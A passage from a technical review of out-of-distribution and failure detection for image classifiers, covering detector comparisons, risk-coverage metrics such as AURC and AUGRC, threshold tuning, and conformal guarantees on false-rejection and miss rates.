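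A minimum distance between normal inputs and anomalies is a more useful assumption. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri, gives a method that works if every anomaly is more than a known distance δ from every normal input. The method is a nearest-neighbour detector with δ as its threshold, so it accepts an input only if the input lies within δ of a training example. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false-rejection rate falls towards zero as the training examples fill the region of normal inputs.

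Filling that region can take an enormous amount of data. If normal inputs vary along ten independent directions and the designer must cover ten intervals in each, there are ten billion cells to fill. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that having no overlap between normal inputs and anomalies isn't enough in general without a minimum distance between them, even if the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. A sufficiently smooth density for either the normal inputs or the anomalies can replace the minimum distance.

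The theorems apply to whatever representation the detector receives. Photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart as images, but their features overlapped in the three-class network. A designer who relies on a minimum distance therefore has to show that the network preserves it.

### Models trained on much more than the listed classes

One reply to Li and colleagues is to use a network that has learned about far more objects than the task requires. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it may have learned the difference between cats and dogs even if only "cat" is on the list of answers. The designer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP turns the image into a vector v and each caption into a vector uₖ, and a softmax compares them:

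pₖ = exp(cos(v, uₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, uⱼ)/T)

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and T is a temperature. The usual score is the largest pₖ. Suppose T is 0.05 and the listed classes are cat, truck and aeroplane. A cat whose similarities to these classes are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.17 scores 0.86, while a dog with 0.24, 0.18 and 0.17 scores 0.65. The dog scores lower because it matches "cat" less well than the cat does, though the score still compares only the listed classes.

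CLIP detects some anomalies well and others poorly. Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested one version with the Pascal VOC classes as its list. At 95% acceptance, it missed 10.5% of iNaturalist photographs and 57.1% of images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With ImageNet's classes, it missed 42.3% of anomalies on average, and a more elaborate score, GL-MCM, lowered this to 35.3%. Combining layers did better than either score, but two newer models of the same general type, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, didn't gain as much from it.

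Training on captions has no clear advantage over other large-scale training. Müller and Hein's corrected Mahalanobis distance missed 26.7% of anomalies on a SwinV2 transformer, but they tested different anomalies, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Broad pre-training can also make a test easier than real use. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that some of those first trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, though their accuracy on normal images hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so those models had already learned about the "novel" objects. This helps if the same objects turn up in operation, but the better test results are little evidence that the models would detect something absent from ImageNet-21K, such as a rare machine fault.

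### Finding the signal without anomalies

Another reply is that designers can identify the useful feature directions from normal data after all. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, applied principal component analysis to the training features alone and kept the directions that explained most of their variation. They then replaced each input's features with

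ĥ = PPᵀ(h − μ) + μ

where μ is the average training feature vector and the columns of P are the directions kept. This improved many scores on convolutional networks. On transformers, it worked better to compute separate directions for each class and use those of the predicted class.

So some irrelevant variation can be removed without examples of anomalies, although Li and colleagues' results on the transformers might suggest otherwise. But ViM detects anomalies from variation outside the main directions, all of which the filter discards. If an anomaly differs from normal inputs only in a discarded direction, the filter hides it.

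Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a network, using eight measurements of how tightly and evenly its training features cluster by class. They fitted the prediction on one type of network, using known anomalies, and applied it to another type without any. The predicted shortlists came 55% to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single score did. This comparison favours the shortlists, because each was judged by its best member, and a designer without known anomalies would have to guess which member that was.

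Work independent of Li and colleagues suggests that the information is often present but hard to find. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained networks to classify scanned documents, leaving out one class each time to serve as the anomaly. For each document, Balachandran switched off parts of the network 25 times and recorded in 77 numbers how its internal representation changed. The table compares the AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance fitted to normal documents with that of a linear classifier that also learned from labelled anomalies. Both used these 77 numbers.

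| Class left out | Distance, normal data only | Linear classifier, with anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Memos | 0.911 | 0.985 |
| CVs | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Forms | 0.891 | 0.967 |
| Scientific documents | 0.818 | 0.959 |

The gap was much wider for a network that sorted newsgroup posts. When posts about Mac hardware were the anomaly, the linear classifier reached 0.882, while detectors fitted to normal data alone ranged from 0.51 to 0.60. Across 19 tests, the linear classifier reached between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted without anomalies matched it. Balachandran sees these results as supporting Li and colleagues. The results best fit the claim about irrelevant features, since overlapping features would have made the linear classifier fail too. But the distances on documents were still far better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing such scores entirely.

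### Distant anomalies and anomalies known in advance

When anomalies are very different from normal inputs, the features often contain enough information to detect them, but the usual scores make poor use of it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when anomalies differ clearly from normal inputs in both content and style, and may not be when they are similar. Yet the networks confidently labelled striped textures that, to a person, look nothing like ImageNet's objects. Li and colleagues attribute much of the Mahalanobis distance's error on textures and iNaturalist to irrelevant directions.

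Designers can use that information if they know what the anomalies will look like. If they have representative examples, detection becomes an ordinary classification problem, and they can estimate the ratio of normal to anomalous density that Neyman and Pearson's test requires. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class for anomalies can work in this case.

They consider the condition unrealistic for driving, where each unfamiliar situation may be different. It is easier to meet in a closed setting such as a hospital, which could collect X-rays of the wrong body part, failed exposures and known diseases outside the network's list, and train an extra class on them. The class could still miss a disease left out of the collection if its X-rays looked more like the listed diseases than like the collected anomalies. The extra class in Li and colleagues' test missed the hamsters for the same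 reason.

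## Do comparisons between detectors hold on new data and models?

Papers that propose a detector usually report that it beats earlier ones on standard image datasets. An engineer choosing a detector for a car or a hospital needs to know whether it would also beat the others on their own network and data. Hassan and colleagues' results gave reason for doubt, since SCALE was among the best methods on one network and worse than guessing on another. The best evidence comes from studies that run many detectors under the same conditions, particularly when the researchers aren't promoting a detector of their own.

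### Early comparisons

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, observed that developers tested most detectors on one selected scenario with one metric, so nobody could tell which was best for a car. They proposed a common test with four data sets, six cases and seven metrics. The cases include a simulated sunny motorway with fog or city streets as the anomaly, and real daytime driving with night or rain as the anomaly. They ran only two detectors on three of the cases, and never both on the same case, so the study does not compare the two.

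Its figures still show why one metric isn't enough. The softmax maximum separated CIFAR-10 images from Tiny ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.857, but it caught only 28% of the anomalies at a false-rejection rate of 5%. The network was 91.9% accurate on normal images. To match that accuracy on an equal mix of normal images and anomalies, the detector had to reject 77% of all images, including more than half of the normal ones.

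In a follow-up, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways each and tested two detectors after every tenth pass through the training data. AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy. For the softmax maximum, it was 0.805 on the least accurate of the six final networks (86.1%) and 0.875 on the most accurate (94.6%). If this held generally, engineers could improve detection by training a more accurate classifier.

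The miss rate, by contrast, rose as the network became more accurate. With the threshold set to reject 95% of normal images, the DenseNet's softmax detector missed 0.15% of anomalies when the network was 89.8% accurate, 0.24% at 93.1% and 0.49% at 94.6%. (The paper's table seems to print these figures under another metric's heading.) Henriksson and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting and to anomalies that resemble the training images. No working system could reject 95% of its normal inputs, so the rise matters mainly because it shows that two metrics can give conflicting results for the same detector.

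In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) then tested whether newer scores were better than softmax at finding ordinary mistakes. They compared nine scores on six data sets, ranging from tiny pictures of kidney cells to large photographs of the retina. The tests included no novel classes. The scores included ensembles, dropout at test time, distances between features and an extra network trained to predict errors.

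None of the methods tested consistently beat the softmax maximum. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate (from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, for example) but weren't consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A score based on distances in feature space did well on some data sets but badly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the features of the classes overlapped more. The scores that need less computation were also tested on two other types of network, and again none consistently beat the softmax maximum.

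Bernhardt and colleagues also removed an unfair advantage that some earlier papers had given to new methods. Those papers compared a network trained with dropout against a softmax baseline trained without it, but dropout during training can itself change how well a network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their main networks with dropout and switched it on at test time only for the score that needs it.

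### Measuring the network and detector together

Bernhardt and colleagues measured only how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, and deliberately left out the network's accuracy. The opposite view is that accuracy has to count, because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. Such a method could improve its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors were easy to detect.

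The risk-coverage curve is the usual way to count both. Coverage is the share of decisions that the detector accepts, and risk is the share of accepted decisions that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) stresses that the two depend on each other, since stricter rejection lowers coverage and usually lowers risk too. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

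Suppose a network makes five decisions, three right and two wrong. From highest score to lowest, detector A ranks them wrong, right, right, right, wrong, and detector B ranks them right, wrong, wrong, right, right. The last two columns give the share of all five decisions that are both wrong and accepted.

| Decisions accepted | Risk, A | Risk, B | Wrong and accepted, A | Wrong and accepted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
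| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 49.7% | 41.3% | 24% | 28% |

B has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.413 compared with 0.497 for A, even though A correctly ranks three of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer and B only two. A's AURC is poor mostly because of the first row, where the only accepted decision is wrong.

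Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) corrected this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* by averaging the share of all decisions that are both wrong and accepted. This average, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), is 0.24 for A and 0.28 for B, which puts A first.

The difference grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 decisions, an error with the highest score adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. The extra weight in the AURC comes from levels of coverage at which the system accepts only a handful of decisions out of thousands, and no engineer would run it that way. This weakens the argument that highly confident errors deserve the extra weight because no reasonable threshold will catch them.

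Traub and colleagues found the same fault in real results. On CIFAR-10, one method had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. The cause was a few of the first method's 446 errors, which had very high confidence. Those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the worse AURC was largely due to mistakes in the data set. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which of 13 scores were in the top three on five of the six data sets.

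AUGRC also settles much of the disagreement over accuracy. For a large test set, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − A)·a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the network's accuracy and A is the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, random scores give 0.05 and perfect scores 0.005. If the network is fixed, a is constant and AUGRC ranks the scores exactly as AUROC does, so an engineer who only wants to add a detector to a finished network can use either. The choice matters when the candidates come with different networks, and then AUGRC is the better guide because it counts the errors that get through.

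### Softmax against methods from four fields

The most ambitious of the early comparisons tested methods from separate research fields on the same benchmark. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers in OOD detection, error detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation all claim to catch a classifier's failures but rarely compare their methods across fields. Its benchmark, FD-Shifts, measures how well each score catches wrong answers. The six main data sets include wildlife-camera pictures and tissue samples from several hospitals. The inputs range from ordinary test images through corrupted ones and unfamiliar varieties of known classes to novel classes.

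The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-100. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Softmax maximum | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Novel classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| Novel classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
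| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance on a pre-trained transformer, then the leading method for OOD detection, did better than softmax on two of the three collections of novel classes. On unfamiliar varieties of known classes, its AURC was more than twice that of softmax (lower is better). The softmax maximum, alone or averaged over passes with dropout, was best or close to best on every data set and every kind of change except novel classes, and no other method beat it across the whole range.

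These results use AURC, so its flaw may affect the ranking of closely matched methods. The main finding has held up better. A later comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both AURC and AUGRC, and again found that scores based on softmax probabilities were best at separating right answers from wrong ones on normal images.

An example from Jaeger and colleagues shows why they wanted the measure to include the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates how much probability the classifier gave to the right class, had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than softmax averaged over dropout passes. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate. On AURC, which reflects both error detection and accuracy and where lower is better, dropout scored 67.0 and ConfidNet 72.7.

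They also found that many researchers may have underrated softmax because of a rounding error. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic may round its top probability to exactly 1. All inputs rounded this way get the same score, even though their logits differ. On the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the test images. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. A new method that beats a 32-bit softmax baseline on such a network may outperform it only because of rounding.

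### What changes the ranking

More recent studies have investigated why rankings change. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks. The networks were all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and differed only in training method. The anomalies came from eight datasets, some similar to ImageNet's classes and others as different as handwritten digits.

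They ran the tests with OpenOOD, an open-source framework that gives researchers the same data sets, metrics and implementations. OpenOOD removes many accidental differences between papers, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that in its own comparisons the best detector still changed from one benchmark to another.

Henriksson and colleagues reported that AUROC rose with accuracy, but this held only for the weaker networks. Among networks up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, about 76%, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, it tended to fall slightly (−0.08). Many of the weaker networks had been trained to resist adversarial inputs, which lowers accuracy on normal images.

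Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to modern training recipes. MixUp, a common technique, blends pairs of training images and their labels, which discourages extreme outputs. This makes the classifier more accurate but compresses its features and narrows the range of its top logits, so normal images and anomalies overlap more. Methods that rely on a particular pattern of activations are affected most. For example, a recipe that changes which activations are unusually large can remove the difference that ReAct depends on.

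Several leading detectors gave their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50, probably because their designers developed and tested them on it. SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks (5.15 out of 21), but its results varied widely. GRAM, a method from 2020 that uses statistics of the activations at many layers, had an average rank of 6.54, but its results varied much less. Its average AUROC was only 1.7 points below its AUROC on the original network. GRAM may therefore be the better choice for an engineer who expects to retrain the network.

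Krumpl and colleagues measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The kind of anomaly explained 34%, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the choice of either one alone. The pairing's share rose to 33% when they left out the anomalies closest to ImageNet, on which most detectors struggle. A detector's average over many networks is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on a particular one.

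The ranking also depends on whether the detector should catch errors on familiar inputs as well. The table gives the same study's AUROCs for three comparisons.

| Score | Right answers against wrong answers | Right answers against anomalies | Wrong answers against anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

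All three scores separate correctly classified images from anomalies about equally well. GRAM does not separate correct classifications from incorrect ones at all, which is an advantage for detecting unfamiliar inputs but a serious fault for detecting errors.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the training, the type of network, and how far the anomalies lay from the normal images. They compared 22 scores on four data sets and used CLIP to measure the distance for each collection of anomalies. This distance depends on the normal images as well as the anomalies, so house numbers fell in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR images but in the far group for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet.

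On a VGG network, the energy score and maximum logit were among the best for near anomalies, while scores based on distances or directions in feature space did better for far ones. On a transformer, no family of scores led for near anomalies, and methods that measure what remains after reconstructing the features did better for far ones. Mahalanobis++ was rarely among the best scores on the smaller data sets, but on ImageNet it came first in 34% of the tests, more often than any other score.

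These patterns aren't yet regular enough for an engineer to choose a detector without testing the candidates on the actual network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's predicted shortlists worked between closely related convolutional networks, but on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

Krumpl and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the top methods from established benchmarks are usually reliable for a network with standard training. For one trained with heavy regularisation, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis distance. Their detailed evidence comes from one architecture, though they report that a smaller test on transformers supported the main findings.

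### Normal objects among the anomalies

Some disagreements between studies come from faults in the tests. Henriksson and colleagues admit that some of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, such as animals and vehicles, also occur in CIFAR-10. Their 2019 test counted every accepted Tiny ImageNet picture as an error, even if it showed a car and the network had labelled it correctly.

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose 20% of the supposed anomalies show familiar objects and look just like normal images. A perfect detector of novel classes would score them the same as normal images, so its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it would also accept 95% of the familiar objects, giving an apparent miss rate of 19%. Another detector might react only to a difference in how the two collections were photographed or resized. It could get an AUROC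 of 1 without recognising any novel class, but it would fail on a novel object seen through the system's own camera.

Careful selection solves part of the problem. The images in NINCO, one of the collections that Krumpl and colleagues used, were inspected by hand to exclude familiar objects. An engineer can do the same with a few hundred pictures, and can reduce the other risk by taking normal images and anomalies with the same camera.

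### Tuning on the test anomalies

A detector has an advantage if its designer tuned it on the kind of anomaly that appears in the test. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, for example, missed far fewer house numbers after tuning on other house numbers than after tuning on adversarial images. A published table may show only the better result.

Even a common framework doesn't entirely remove this advantage. Krumpl and colleagues describe their 21 detectors as needing no OOD examples, but they tuned the adjustable ones on a validation set of both normal images and anomalies. This treats the adjustable detectors alike but may give them an advantage over detectors with nothing to tune. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned theirs on normal images only, which is closer to what most engineers could do.

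A fairer test leaves out one kind of anomaly at a time. For a car, engineers could tune each detector on fog and night images and test it on snow, then tune it on fog and snow and test it on night images. They would learn how well the tuning transfers, but not how the detector would handle something unlike all three. Software such as Azeem and colleagues' Monitizer can automate much of this work.

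The engineer's own test may be too small to show which detector is best. With 100 anomalies, a detector with a true miss rate of 10% will usually miss between 4 and 16 of them, so another that misses 13 isn't clearly worse. If the leading detectors are this close, computing requirements and stability after retraining are better grounds for choosing than the number of misses.

### Averages that hide the operating point

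AUROC, AURC and AUGRC all average over thresholds that the system will never use. If a driving system has to accept at least 99% of its decisions, only the part of the risk-coverage curve between 99% and 100% coverage matters, but the rest of the curve can determine which detector scores best. When engineers can rule out some levels of coverage, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the remaining part of the curve.

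In the 2019 study by Henriksson and colleagues, an autoencoder separated sunny motorway images from both fog and city streets with an AUROC of 1, but the plotted scores show that the city images came much closer to the motorway images than the fog did. AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. With a slightly different camera or slightly duller weather, the motorway scores might fall far enough to overlap with the city scores but not with the fog scores.

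An engineer comparing detectors should therefore decide what false-rejection rate the system can tolerate, compare miss rates at that rate separately for each kind of anomaly, and look at the plotted scores. If the tolerable rate is 1%, the test needs thousands of normal images, because 500 would produce only about five false rejections.

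## Can a threshold be set before the anomalies are known?

An engineer needs examples of anomalies to compare miss rates at a tolerable false-rejection rate. But the detector needs a threshold from its first day in operation, usually before anyone has collected such examples, so most designers set it from normal data alone. They score a validation set of normal inputs not used in training and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. With 2,000 validation images, the threshold is roughly the hundredth-lowest score.

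The 95% figure reflects how papers report miss rates more than what any car or hospital needs. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) found no earlier general study of how to choose a detector's threshold, only vague advice that a high proportion of normal inputs should pass.

### What 95% acceptance means in operation

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 1,000 of them on anomalies, and its detector misses 60% of the anomalies. Li and colleagues found about that miss rate for common output scores on ImageNet. If the detector also rejects 5% of the 999,000 normal inputs, it raises 49,950 false alarms and catches 400 anomalies, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At 30 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 5,400 false alarms an hour.

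If f is the false-rejection rate, m the miss rate and π the share of anomalies, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be real while the detector still catches 400 anomalies, f would have to be 0.04%. The engineer can reach that rate by lowering the threshold, but the detector will then catch fewer than 400.

The 60% miss rate falls within the published ranges. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, cite miss rates of 60% to 96% under the 95% convention in the OpenOOD benchmark. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, give a range of 32% to 91% when CIFAR-10 supplies the normal images. The convention fixes the false-alarm rate, but the miss rate still depends on which anomalies occur.

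### Tuning the threshold on known anomalies

A high AUROC doesn't help to choose the threshold. Dang and colleagues point out that it suggests a good threshold exists, but not that it is easy to find. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies follow one with mean −2 and the same variance. The AUROC is 0.92. The 95% convention puts the threshold at −1.64, which misses 36% of anomalies. Raising it to −1 would cut the misses to 16% but increase false rejections from 5% to 16% of normal inputs. If the anomalies had a mean of −4 instead, the same change would add just as many false rejections but cut the misses only from 0.9% to 0.1%. The normal scores are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which threshold is better.

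Dang and colleagues measured how much an engineer gains by knowing the anomalies in advance. They built 24 detectors from three image data sets, two networks for each data set and four scores (the softmax maximum, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and Henzinger and colleagues' boxes). They tested each detector on nine threats of the same kinds as in Guérin and colleagues' study (novel classes, altered images and adversarial attacks). As in that study, they wanted the detector to reject wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs.

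For every detector and threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

- normal images only;
- normal images and examples of the threat to come;
- normal images and examples of the other eight threats;
- normal images and examples of all nine.

They then tested each threshold on fresh normal images and fresh examples of the threat. The tuning images came with labels, so even the first set contained some known errors.

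Tuning meant trying every possible threshold and keeping the one that scored best on some criterion. Dang and colleagues started with F1, a common choice that combines precision (the share of rejected answers that were wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers rejected):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of the 864 runs, this produced a threshold that rejected every test input, because the tuning sets were imbalanced between right and wrong answers. Suppose a set contains 900 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. A much more useful threshold, which catches 720 of the errors and rejects only 10 right answers, has an F1 of 0.88.

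They tried two remedies. They repeated examples of the rarer outcome until the set was better balanced, and they replaced F1 with the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct answers accepted. This mean is zero for a detector that rejects everything.

With both remedies, tuning the threshold on the threat the system would later face worked best. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the results worse, and once those eight were included, removing the later threat made no measurable difference. When the later threat was unknown, adding the other eight to the normal images improved results under balanced F1 but worsened them under the geometric mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach. Tuning on normal images alone with the geometric mean did as well on F1 as tuning on the larger set with balanced F1, and better on the geometric mean.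 They therefore advise engineers who can't predict the threat to tune on normal data alone.

The table shows one of their examples, a Mahalanobis detector for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a simple adversarial attack. They picked it because the choice of tuning set made an especially large difference.

| Tuning set | Criterion | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
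| Normal only | balanced F1 | 2.9% | 45.1% |
| Normal only | geometric mean | 9.1% | 31.9% |
| Normal and this attack | balanced F1 | 9.1% | 31.9% |
| Normal and this attack | geometric mean | 12.1% | 28.7% |
| Normal and other threats | balanced F1 | 6.3% | 35.1% |
| Normal and other threats | geometric mean | 38.7% | 15.7% |

The AUROC is 0.848 in every row because the scores never change, but the miss rate ranges from 3% to 39%. The other threats spread the tuning scores widely. They included altered images that the detector scored as abnormal but the network got right, and barely altered images that the detector scored as normal but the network got wrong. Choosing the threshold by balanced F1 made it too strict, and choosing it by the geometric mean made it far too lenient.

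Dang and colleagues also tested the 95% convention, here meaning a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers in the tuning set. Compared with tuning by the geometric mean, it caught fewer errors and did worse on F1 and the geometric mean, whichever tuning set they used. It did better on precision and, by construction, accepted more right answers. This result counts for less in a working system because the geometric mean treats the two error rates as equally important. In the table, it leads to thresholds that reject 16% to 32% of right answers, which would make most systems unusable. A designer who can put a cost on each kind of error, as Chow's rule requires, should tune for the lowest expected cost instead.

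### A guaranteed limit on false rejections

Normal data are usually plentiful, so the false-rejection rate can at least come with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use conformal inference, a statistical method that works with any score. The engineer sets aside n normal inputs that played no part in building the detector, called the calibration set. For a new input x, the p-value is

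u(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1)

The value u(x) is small when few normal inputs score as low as x. The detector rejects x if u(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the highest acceptable false-rejection rate.

To see why this works, suppose x is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs. Its score is then one of n + 1 scores from that source and is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to n + 1. If no two scores are equal, u(x) is the rank of x divided by n + 1, so the detector rejects x when its rank is at most ε(n + 1). At most ε(n + 1) of the n + 1 ranks satisfy this, so the probability of rejection is at most ε. Ties can only raise u(x), which makes rejection less likely.

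With n calibration inputs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 of them. With fewer, the detector stays within the limit by never rejecting anything. With exactly 999, it rejects an input only if that input scores lower than every calibration input.

The conformal method still sets a threshold on s(x), at the k-th lowest calibration score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. With n = 1,999 calibration inputs and a limit of ε = 5%, k is 100, which puts the threshold almost exactly where the 95% convention would. The method mainly adds a proof and a minimum sample size.

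The proof averages over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, but a real system has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-values of all later inputs depend on this set. If its scores are unusually high, every later p-value tends to be too small, and the extra false rejections don't average out however long the system runs.

This risk is easy to calculate when the threshold is the lowest calibration score. The actual false-rejection rate exceeds r only if none of the n calibration inputs came from the lowest-scoring share r of normal inputs, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With 999 inputs, the rate has a 37% chance of exceeding the intended 0.1% and a 14% chance of exceeding 0.2%. To be 95% sure that it stays within 0.1%, the engineer needs 2,995 calibration inputs. Bates and colleagues construct p-values with this stronger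 kind of guarantee for all thresholds at once, though the detector may then catch fewer anomalies.

Conformal p-values also address the many false alarms in the earlier example. An operator may want to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false, averaged over repeated use. A standard procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α.

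For the million decisions above and a limit of 10%, catching 400 anomalies would mean about 444 alarms. The largest p-value among them could be at most 444 × 0.1 / 1,000,000, or 0.000044, so the calibration set would need at least 22,500 inputs. The procedure also needs all the p-values before it can decide on any of them, so it suits a daily review of financial transactions better than decisions in a moving car.

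Pooling p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomaly can cause too many false alarms. Fisher's method, the usual test, assumes that the p-values are independent, but these are dependent because they are computed from the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues found that, in large samples with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

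### Misses, drift and hidden anomalies

The conformal proof assumes nothing about the anomalies, so it can't bound the miss rate. The proof holds even if the score is a random number. A detector that rejects the lowest 5% of random numbers stays within the guaranteed false-rejection rate but misses 95% of anomalies.

The proof also fails if normal inputs change after calibration. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian, and wear on a camera lowers all of them by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false rejections then rejects 12.6% of normal inputs, and one set for 0.1% rejects 0.48%, almost five times the limit. A single calibration before launch therefore can't show that the system will operate safely throughout its deployment as its environment changes, which Hodge and colleagues say a safety case must show.

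Engineers can watch for some of this drift by monitoring the rejection rate. If anomalies are rare, nearly all rejections are false, so a lasting rise in the rate means either that normal inputs have changed or that anomalies have become more common. Upward drift in scores is harder to notice because it makes rejections rarer. If anomalies' scores also rise, the detector will miss more of them.

The calibration set can also contain unnoticed anomalies. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this usually makes the detector reject too few inputs, so the false-rejection rate stays well below the limit but the detector catches fewer anomalies. At a limit of 0.1% with 999 calibration inputs, a single unnoticed anomaly sets the threshold if it has the lowest score. If one recorded input in a thousand is anomalous, a calibration set of that size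 would contain about one anomaly on average, so someone should at least inspect the lowest-scoring inputs. If anomalies tend to score higher than normal inputs, unnoticed ones raise the threshold instead, and the false-rejection rate can exceed the limit.

### Limiting misses with unlabelled data

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) found a way to limit missed anomalies without labelled examples of them. Their example is a classifier that identifies insects in water samples to track environmental change. Biologists have clean pictures of the known species, but every new sample also contains some unknown ones. Nobody has labelled the unknown insects, though biologists may have a reasonable idea of how common they are.

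Let A₀(t) be the share of clean inputs that the detector accepts at threshold t, and Aₘ(t) the share of the unlabelled mixture that it accepts. If a share π of the mixture is anomalous and M(t) is the miss rate, then

Aₘ(t) = (1 − π)A₀(t) + πM(t)

Solving for the miss rate gives

M(t) = A₀(t) − (A₀(t) − Aₘ(t)) / π

The engineer can measure everything on the right except π. Suppose π is 10% and the detector accepts 95% of clean inputs and 87% of the mixture. The miss rate is 0.95 − 0.08/0.1, or 15%. If that is too high, the engineer raises t until the estimate falls to the target.

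An upper limit on π is enough, provided that anomalies tend to score lower than normal inputs. Overstating π makes the subtracted term smaller, which raises the estimated miss rate and makes the threshold stricter. With π set to 20% in the example, the estimate would be 55% instead of 15%. The guarantee still holds, but the detector rejects more normal inputs than it needs to.

Division by π also magnifies measurement errors. If the detector really accepts 88% of such mixtures and not 87%, the miss rate is 25%. Liu and colleagues proved that the miss rate stays within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ if the clean set and the mixture each contain more than

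n = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε²) · ((2 − π)/π)²

inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to about 7,900 inputs if half of the mixture is anomalous, 315,000 at 10%, 35 million at 1% and 3.5 billion at 0.1%.

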